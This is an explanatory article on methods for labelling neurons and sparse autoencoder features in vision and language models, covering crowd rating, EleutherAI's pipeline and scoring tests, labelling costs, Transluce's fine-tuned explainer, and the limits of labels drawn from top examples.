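Neuronpedia has millions of labels, and nobody reads most of them. One entry under *np_acts-logits-general* consists of hundreds of words of the explainer's reasoning, which breaks off at "Let's reconsider". Five of 20 recent labels under *np_token-act-pair-logits* describe the feature as unclear or its texts as seemingly random. The site also stores scores for some labels, such as EleutherAI's fuzzing score, and researchers have since audited these scores.

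### A smaller question for the crowd

Volunteers in the game had to find a pattern and put it into words. *Beyond Top Activations* gives a crowd a much easier job. Its raters, on the paid-task site Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a label and 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept. The researchers then worked out whether the label suited a neuron by calculating the correlation between the raters' answers and the neuron's activations.

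Earlier crowdsourced studies usually showed people only the images that activate a neuron most, so they accepted labels that were too broad or that fit only the strongest activations. Checking a label against all 50,000 images in the dataset avoids both problems but costs about $600.

A random sample is cheaper but often useless. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a concept, a random sample of 180 has only a 16% chance of including even one. The researchers therefore sampled the most informative images more often. Ideally, the chance q of choosing an image x would follow the size of its contribution to the correlation:

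q(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|

Here ā is the neuron's activation and c̄ is whether the concept is present, both adjusted for their averages. The true c̄ isn't known until raters have checked the images, so the researchers first estimated it with SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. To guard against SigLIP's mistakes, they gave its choices a weight of 80% and uniform random choice a weight of 20%. They then corrected for the uneven sampling. For example, an image that was 50 times as likely to be picked as under uniform random choice counted one fiftieth as much. This sampling method reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, though it helped little with concepts that SigLIP could barely recognise.

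The raters were also wrong in about 23% of judgements, which makes a majority vote unreliable when a concept is rare. If a concept appears in 5% of images and two out of three raters say it is present, the chance that they are right is only 15% by Bayes' rule. Even if all three say yes, the chance is only 66%. The researchers used these probabilities in place of votes, and in another version replaced the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image. Combining the ratings this way cut the number needed by a further factor of about three.

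According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, each task of 15 images cost six cents (five for the rater and one for Mechanical Turk), or 0.4 cents per judgement. With 180 images and three raters per image, evaluating a label cost $2.16. The whole study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 without the two improvements.

Even so, human judgements aren't always worth the money. In a test on images with known ImageNet classes, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per neuron. Combining the two worked best between about 100 and 1,000 judgements, and people alone were best only above that range, where a label costs about $4 or more. SigLIP recognises many ImageNet classes well, so human judgements may be worth paying for at smaller budgets when the concepts are less familiar.

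The quality of the crowd also matters. On that test, agreement between crowd raters was 0.40 by Fleiss' kappa, compared with 0.77 for three of the paper's authors. In the main study, the crowd's agreement fell to 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other, partly because some labels, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were obscure.

### Which labels did best

The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Linear Explanations normally labels a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, but in this study it could use only one. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose from existing concepts, while DnD and MAIA use language models to write descriptions. The table gives the average correlations, first from human ratings alone and then with SigLIP's estimates included.

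| Method | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, people | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The columns with SigLIP probably overstate its performance, because this version of the method also used SigLIP to choose its labels. The ratings from people alone are noisier but avoid that problem. In those ratings, the method's lead over the other three methods is statistically significant, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not significant for either network.

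The poor results for language models are more surprising. MAIA, which used GPT-4o, cost roughly $0.65 to $1.16 per neuron and sometimes wrote the best label, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but the quality of its labels varied a lot. The researchers think that both language-model methods focus too much on the strongest activations and so write labels that are too specific, whereas Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations. DnD ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the best current explainers could do.

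No method did well in absolute terms. Even a correlation of 0.245 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The neurons themselves are part of the problem, as they were in GPT-2 XL. One ResNet-50 neuron fires on both trains and invertebrates, while a ViT-B-16 neuron that seems to fire only on mountain goats got a label with a correlation above 0.5. The researchers suggest that language models might be better at labeling sparse autoencoder features, which more often have a single meaning that the top examples can reveal.

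## EleutherAI's pipeline: labelling millions of sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder features are easier to label than neurons, but there are far more of them. The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely in 2023 split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. The three autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all from one layer of one model. In the smallest autoencoder, 2% of features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 15.5 million features to label across the three.

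### Anthropic's ratings, by hand and by machine

In the 2023 study, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Bricken and colleagues distrusted top examples, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning until someone looks at its weaker activations. They therefore divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn looked at these examples and at the tokens the unit makes more likely to come next, thought of a label, and then gave points:

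| What Jermyn rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the label | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether promoted tokens that don't fit are clearly weaker than those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the label is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits and so can't get the extra point. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn could think of no label for a typical neuron. The gap is too large to be due to chance, although Jermyn, who was also an author, did all the ratings.

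For a larger comparison, the team had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, write labels from 49 short examples per unit. Ten came from the strongest activation interval, 24 from the other intervals and five from random text. The last ten contained the tokens that most strongly activate the unit, but in contexts where they might not activate it. In a separate call, Claude 2 used the label to predict activations on 60 new examples, 20 of which again showed these tokens out of context. If a feature fires on "the" only in texts about machine learning, the label "the" will lead to poor predictions on those 20 examples, whereas such a broad label would score better on random text. Claude 2 predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons.

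The researchers also tested whether the labels predict how a unit affects the model's output. Claude 2 read a label and judged whether the unit would promote particular tokens. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected by chance.

A control by Bricken and colleagues complicates the first of these results. They shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Its features had a higher median simulation score than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's features fire on one token regardless of context, so their labels are easy to write and predict their activations very well. A high score is therefore evidence that a label fits, but not that the model has learned anything worth labelling. The test on promoted tokens did distinguish the two models, because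 Claude 2 did no better than chance on the shuffled one.

By 2024, people did much less of the rating. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote labels for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and then predicted their activations. It also rated how well activating texts matched the labels, on the 0-to-3 scale used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features again did better than neurons on both measures. The researchers inspected 50 features and 50 neurons themselves and checked some of Opus's ratings, but they report no blinded human ratings like Jermyn's. The 100 features were about one in 10,000 of those in the smallest autoencoder.

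### From activations to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline for labelling every feature. They built it at EleutherAI, which publishes the code as a library called delphi. Much of their work was on autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The larger set has 131,072 features for each of the model's 42 layers, about 5.5 million in all. The pipeline has four steps:

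1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text, mostly from the web, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires.
3. Put markers around the activating tokens in each passage, list their activations underneath, and ask an explainer for a short label. The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.
4. Give the label to a scorer, which uses it to tell activating passages from others.

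One of the worked examples in the prompt shows three passages with the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked. The activations listed under the first passage are 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Unlike OpenAI's format, the prompt keeps the passages whole.

The choice of text determines which features can get a label. In the larger Gemma autoencoders, 15% of features never fired on the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When the researchers used stretches of 1,024 tokens, only 5% never fired. With the Pile, a collection closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% never fired, even with short stretches. A feature that looks dead on one set of text may therefore fire on another. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to show patterns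 that run over several paragraphs, and Paulo and colleagues left features that respond to such patterns for later work.

The researchers show labels for a randomly chosen sentence, so readers can see ordinary results as well as good ones. One feature is labelled "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which is clear and scored well. Another, from the model's first layer, has a label that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". This description covers most nouns, and its scores were not far above chance.

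### Four ways to test a label

Simulation requires a value for every token, but Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction is enough for sparse autoencoder features. Such a feature is at zero on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it fires and much less from how strongly. They introduced four tests on this basis. (They also have a fifth, which concerns the effects of steering a feature.)

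Suppose the label is "words for American football positions, specifically the tight end". In **detection**, the scorer sees five passages at a time and predicts which ones activate the feature. It should choose a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passages don't mark which tokens are active.

In **fuzzing**, the passages have marked tokens, and the scorer predicts whether the marks are in the right place. It should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked, even if the rest of that passage discusses football. A label that gives the right words but the wrong context can therefore score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

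**Surprisal** uses a language model's own predictions. If a label is good, reading it first should make an activating passage less surprising. For a passage x and a label z, the test calculates

value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability the model gives to the passage and z₀ is the filler label "Various unrelated sentences". If the real label makes the Gronkowski passage eight times as probable as the filler does, the value is log 8, or about 2.1. The score is the chance that a random activating passage has a higher value than a random non-activating one, so 0.5 means the label is useless and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

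**Embedding** uses the label like a search query. A small model turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers, and the test measures how similar each passage's list is to the label's. The score is again the chance that an activating passage ranks above a non-activating one.

For detection and fuzzing, EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the activating passages that the scorer accepts and the non-activating ones that it rejects. In a blog post of July 2024 about an earlier version of the pipeline, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages and 20 others for detection. Suppose a scorer accepts 40 of the 50 and rejects 18 of the 20:

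balanced accuracy = (40/50 + 18/20) / 2 = (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85

A scorer that accepted every passage would be right on 50 of the 70, an accuracy of 71%. Its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. The later paper mostly uses 100 passages of each kind, and in those cases accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal.

A label that scores 0.85 can still produce mostly false alarms in practice, because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text. Suppose a feature fires in 10 of 10,000 passages, and someone uses the label above to find them. They will find 8 of the 10, but the scorer will also wrongly accept 10% of the other 9,990, or about 1,000 passages.

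Random passages also make the non-activating half of the test easy, so detection penalises broad labels as little as simulation does. An example is the label "stop" for a feature that fires on "don't stop". Detection does penalise labels that are too narrow. If the feature also fires on "won't stop", the label "stop after don't" loses points because the scorer rejects those passages. Paulo and colleagues suggest a harder test that uses passages that activate similar features, and they cite work in which many labels were not specific enough to distinguish a feature from similar ones.

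### Where the tests disagree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels with simulation and the four new tests. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with simulation scores (0.75), which makes sense because both tests depend on finding the right tokens. The correlation with simulation was 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. Embedding and surprisal scores correlated with each other (0.79), probably because both tests respond to the general subject of a passage.

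The same label can score very differently on different tests. One feature's label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the word "is" was marked for the scorer, but 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains a verb like that. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A marked web address is easy to recognise, but the simulator had to predict which parts of the address the feature fires on.

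To compare the tests with human judgement, the researchers had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activating tokens). The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the average human rating.

| Test | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
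| Embedding | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection therefore do about as well as simulation, at a fraction of the price. Fuzzing's lead is less certain, because with 81 labels, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.44 to 0.72. The wording of the scale also suggests that raters saw only activating passages. If so, they could not have noticed an overly broad label, and a test's agreement with them is not evidence that the test can detect one.

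EleutherAI's earlier post gives another reason to be cautious about fuzzing. Its scorer was reasonably good at accepting correctly marked passages but very bad at rejecting wrongly marked ones, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. The later results look better, but a fuzzing score still depends on the scorer as well as the label. For the same labels, the median score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer and 0.76 with the 70B version.

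### Top examples or the whole range

Which 40 passages should the explainer see? Paulo and colleagues tried three answers on a set of more than 500 features: the passages with the strongest activations, a random sample of all activating passages, and equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. They tested every label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth, and 100 non-activating ones. These are the median scores:

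| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are small compared with those between features. For labels written from the strongest passages, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ranges from 0.64 to 0.83. These labels even score highest on embedding, perhaps because short, concrete labels are easier to match by similarity.

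The kinds of error differ more than the averages. Labels from the strongest passages were better at excluding text that does not activate the feature, but they missed more of the text that does, especially where the activation was weak. Labels from the whole range also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. (Paulo and colleagues call this higher specificity and lower sensitivity, using the two words roughly the other way round from Bricken and colleagues.)

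Two features from Gemma 2 9B show how each choice of passages can lead to a poor label. For the first feature, the strongest passages led to a label about "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. Passages from the whole range led to a longer label that covers buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The longer label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the shorter one. The feature probably responds to the letters "buff" whatever they mean. Neither label describes it quite that way, but a reader could work it out only from the longer one.

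For the second feature, the strongest passages were about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them scored 0.89 on both tests. The random sample was so varied that the explainer missed the common theme and wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession", which fits nearly any English text. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than chance.

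Paulo and colleagues conclude that sampling from the whole range is usually better, and EleutherAI had found the same pattern with GPT-2. But the test is somewhat biased towards that result because it counts weak activations as much as strong ones. Someone who cares mainly about what a feature does when it fires strongly could reasonably prefer a label based on the strongest passages. Since the two kinds of label fail on different features, one could also write both and keep whichever scores higher.

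Most other choices made little difference. Showing the explainer 10 passages gave a median fuzzing score of 0.73, 40 gave 0.76 and 60 gave 0.75. Listing the activations added about 0.01. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took longer and gave no clear improvement. In the earlier experiments, it also led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

### Llama, Claude and a person

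Labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models available, and those a person wrote for 100 features. The table again gives medians.

| Labeller | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
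| Person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The human labels scored clearly higher on simulation, so "alike" is less accurate there than for fuzzing and detection, which take less compute. Those two tests may also be too coarse to show why one label is better than another. EleutherAI's blog post notes that people don't always write labels with fuzzing and detection in mind, and that the labels people find good might need a different test. Paulo and colleagues also hadn't adjusted their prompt for Claude, which might have done better with a different one.

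Scores depended much more on whether features or neurons were being labelled than on which model wrote the explanations. For Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for the larger autoencoders' features and 0.62 for neurons, even though the researchers made neurons easier to label by counting only the 32 most active ones on each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.81 and 0.55. Features of an autoencoder with random weights also scored 0.55, so by this measure Llama's neurons were no easier to label than random directions. Low scores for neurons, including many of those in OpenAI's project, may therefore have been due more to the neurons themselves than to the model labelling them.

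### What a million labels cost

Testing labels costs more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Test | Tokens per feature | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,200 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,800 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
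| Simulation, one token at a time | 543,600 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulating all tokens at once requires the model's probabilities for the prompt tokens, and companies that sell access to the strongest models don't provide these. Anyone using such a model has to simulate one token at a time, which costs around 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing. Embedding is the cheapest test, at about $50 for 100,000 features.

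Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features, with no breakdown. That seems too low. The Llama prices in the table work out at about $0.34 per million tokens. Each feature has forty passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens, so the passages for a million features contain 1.28 billion tokens and would cost about $435. The instructions, worked examples and lists of activations add to this.

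The $200 figure may assume a shorter prompt or a cheaper model than the paper describes. The blog post puts the cost of a million labels at $160 with GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both figures assume a prompt of about 960 tokens, which is too short to hold 40 passages of 32 tokens.

The post also estimates that the whole pipeline would cost $1,300 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The Claude figure is close to the post's prices for writing the labels and testing each on only five passages, so thorough testing would cost much more. Writing a million labels with Llama probably costs between $400 and $1,500. Testing each label by detection on 100 passages would add $5,880.

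Human labels are much more expensive. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert took six hours to label 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, a million labels would take 60,000 hours, about 30 years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each label would cost $1.20.

| Labeller | Cost of writing a million labels |
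|---|---|
| Person at $20 an hour | $1,200,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $400–1,500 |
| GPT-4o mini | $160 |

Human labelling costs several hundred times as much as machine labelling. The machine prices are from 2024 and the prompts differ in length, but neither a reasonable adjustment for these differences nor a lower wage would close the gap. Experts would cost more than $20 an hour, and using three annotators per unit, as the BERT project did, would triple the human cost. Labelling the 15.5 million active features in Anthropic's three autoencoders by hand would cost nearly $19 million.

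Some features can be labelled without a language model. If a feature's stronger activations involve no more than 20 different tokens, EleutherAI puts each of those tokens into a string of 19 random ones. If the feature still fires, it responds to the token regardless of context, and the token can serve as the label. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers behave this way.

By contrast, testing all of a layer's labels together was still expensive with the older method. Bricken and colleagues considered replacing every feature's activations with ones predicted from its label, to see how much of the model's behaviour the labels capture. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

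### Transluce's fine-tuned explainer

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce looked for a way to get good labels from a much smaller model. They labelled the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B rather than autoencoder features, but the method works for either. It relies on the wide variation between an explainer's attempts. For one neuron, four of five attempts scored between 0.01 and 0.28 on simulation, while the fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. One of the low-scoring attempts described mentions of stability and reliability, which a reader might well have accepted after seeing the word "stable".

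The team therefore generated many labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. To make this practical, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator, training it further on this one task so that it could predict activations directly, without a long prompt. Then they had GPT-4o mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. With 50 attempts, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini did as well as the original would have done with about 150.

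They used it to label all 458,752 neurons, with 25 attempts for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. Activations in this model can be well below zero, and the two directions may need different labels. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as an explainer on the best labels for 8,000 of these neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o mini version it had learned from.

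The database cost $15,951 for labels and $5,174 for simulation, or 4.6 cents per neuron. That is about $46,000 per million neurons, far more than EleutherAI's method costs. But the total covers 50 attempted labels per neuron, so each one cost less than a tenth of a cent to write and score.

Choi and colleagues give no price for the 8B explainer, and they used GPT-4o mini for the database because it gave them labels faster than their own graphics processors could. The 8B explainer has about a ninth as many parameters as EleutherAI's, so it needs far less computing per label, and anyone with a suitable machine can run it without paying a provider. In EleutherAI's comparison, an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B wrote noticeably worse labels than the 70B version. Transluce's results suggest that fine-tuning can make up some or all of that difference, although neither study tested the two explainers side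 by side.

Transluce also compared its fine-tuned GPT-4o mini with a person on 100 neurons. The person was the best of four experts and could see the simulation score and revise a label to improve it. On new text, the model's labels scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the person's, and the model did better on 75 of the 100 neurons.

A simulator trained on machine-written labels might give higher scores to labels in that style, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator. The machine's lead shrank but remained statistically significant, with its labels scoring 0.38 against 0.34 for the person's. The machine had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the person made about three. In EleutherAI's comparison, where the explainer did not choose among many attempts, the person's labels had the higher simulation scores. Much of Transluce's lead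 therefore probably comes from making more attempts than a person practically can.

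## What labels drawn from top examples miss, and how they have been repaired

Transluce's method picks the best of 25 labels, which helps only if the explainer had enough evidence to produce a good one. In most projects so far, that evidence was text on which the unit activates strongly. EleutherAI found that labels based on such text tend to miss the weaker activations. The text may also come from too narrow a collection or mix several meanings, and it shows what triggers a unit but not what the unit does.

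### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In questions from the website Quora, the neuron's top examples included several about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they were sentences about someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

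To see how common this is, the researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, two Wikipedia sets and the novels. BERT adds a special token to each input, and they used the 768 numbers for that token to represent the whole sentence, so each neuron had one activation per sentence. Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences, which were either the top examples of a neuron, the top examples of a random direction, or random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random.

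| Set of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators agreed on far fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they were not simply imagining them. But the patterns changed with the collection. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, although a single set of sentences could contain more than one pattern. The sample included only 25 sets for neurons.

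A more worrying problem is that the top examples of a random direction can also show a pattern. In BERT, they did so just as often as the top examples of a neuron, so a pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that the unit stands for anything in particular. The result was different in Network Dissection's image network, where random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves.

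Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could use the 768 numbers to predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with something in common. That shared feature can differ between collections and may not be what the direction represents. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

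BERT's neurons do have some consistent meaning. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but fewer than a tenth of the regularities in any one collection held in all four.

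### Wider text, and tests on different text

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend fixing this by searching several kinds of text. Later projects have mostly used one large, mixed collection. Feldhus and Kopf list EleutherAI as searching RedPajama, which is mostly web text, and Transluce as searching both web pages and conversations with chatbots. Because a mixed collection contains songs, dates and novels, it is less likely to produce a label that fits only one of them. However, a handful of top examples could still all come from one kind of text.

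The choice of text seems to matter most for rare features. Paulo and colleagues found that label scores hardly changed when they searched the autoencoder's training data instead of another dataset. But features that rarely fired on their sample were about three times as common in their larger Gemma autoencoders as in those with 16,000 features. The researchers suggest that the larger autoencoders had learned more features specific to particular text.

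A label also needs testing on text the labeller has not seen, and the source of that text matters. The label "questions about the meaning of songs" would do well on more Quora questions but badly on novels. Testing on a randomly held-out part of the same collection exposes patterns that arose by chance, but not those specific to the collection.

We don't know how large this problem is for sparse autoencoder features. The BERT study used one activation per sentence, mainly from one layer, whereas these features activate on individual tokens and are zero on most of them.

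### Several labels for one unit

Searching more text doesn't help if the unit itself has several meanings. The explainer then has to pick one of them or write something vague enough to cover them all. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sort the texts into groups before labelling:

1. Run the model on excerpts of 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages, and calculate the unit's average activation on each. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1%.
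2. Use a small language model to turn each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and sort the lists into five clusters with k-means.
3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the 20 excerpts from each cluster with the highest average activation, with the most active tokens in square brackets, and ask for a label.

OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

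Every unit gets five labels, even if it has only one meaning. For one unit, nearly all the labels mentioned units of time. The researchers therefore treat a low average similarity among the five labels as a sign that a unit is polysemantic. This measure could mislead, because the clusters depend on the content of whole excerpts, while the unit may respond to a single word. A unit that responds to "the" would get clusters about five different subjects, and Gemini would have to use the brackets to identify those subjects as irrelevant.

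The researchers tested the labels with *CoSy*'s measure, using texts in place of pictures. It measures how often a text generated from the label activates the unit more than a control text does. The chance level is again 0.5.

| Labels | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 neurons | GPT-2 Small features | Gemma 2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
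| GPT-4's single label | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues' single label | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| PRISM labels from other units, best of five | 0.65 | – | – | – |

The first row overstates PRISM's advantage because it uses the best of PRISM's five labels, selected after scoring. This selection helps a lot, since even the best of five labels taken from other neurons (last row) did as well as GPT-4's label for the right neuron. Still, PRISM's best label scored well above those from other neurons, 0.85 against 0.65, so for GPT-2 XL at least one of PRISM's labels usually fits. The average PRISM label was also about as good as GPT-4's, and PRISM gives five per neuron. But the test doesn't show whether the five together cover everything that activates the neuron.

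The results for sparse autoencoder features are much weaker, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* concludes that neurons gave more reliable labels. That seems to contradict EleutherAI's finding that features are easier to label. The test may partly explain the weak results. Averaging over 512 tokens suits a neuron that is active throughout a text better than a feature that fires on one word. The published formula also counts a tie as a failure, so a feature that stays at zero on both texts would lower the score below chance.

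### Labels from the words a unit promotes

Even a complete list of a unit's triggers can leave out its effect on the model. The feature that fires on business competition, for example, also promotes the concept of war, and a label can include that effect only if it draws on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of finding such effects, both of which produce a list of words for a language model to label.

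The cheaper way is to project the feature onto the vocabulary. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a large matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. One can put the feature's own direction through the same step:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, W_U is the matrix and w contains one score per token. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and asked it for a label. Computing the scores takes one matrix multiplication per feature and no text.

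The other way is to amplify the feature and measure how the model's output changes. The researchers ran the model on 32 random prompts, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value, and calculated the average change in each token's logit. GPT-4o mini then wrote a label from the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. This requires running the model, but it measures the active feature's effect on the output, including any effects that pass through later layers.

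The researchers compared these labels with ordinary ones from top examples, using two tests. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then repeated this with each of two random features. A language model read the label and had to pick the matching set of texts from the three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

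The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. "Residual" features come from the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. "MLP" features come from the layers that contain the neurons.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 residual features | Gemma 2 MLP features | Llama 3.1 residual features | Llama 3.1 neurons |
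|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Amplification | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three in one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Three separate labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

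Labels from top examples did better than labels from either word list on the input test for every kind of unit, but the word lists usually did better on the output test. There, labels from top examples scored 35.1% for Gemma's MLP features and 36.9% for Llama's neurons, hardly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. A reader can learn almost nothing about these units' effects from knowing what triggers them. This fits the causal test by Huang and colleagues, in which using GPT-4's labels to choose which neurons to edit seldom worked better than chance.

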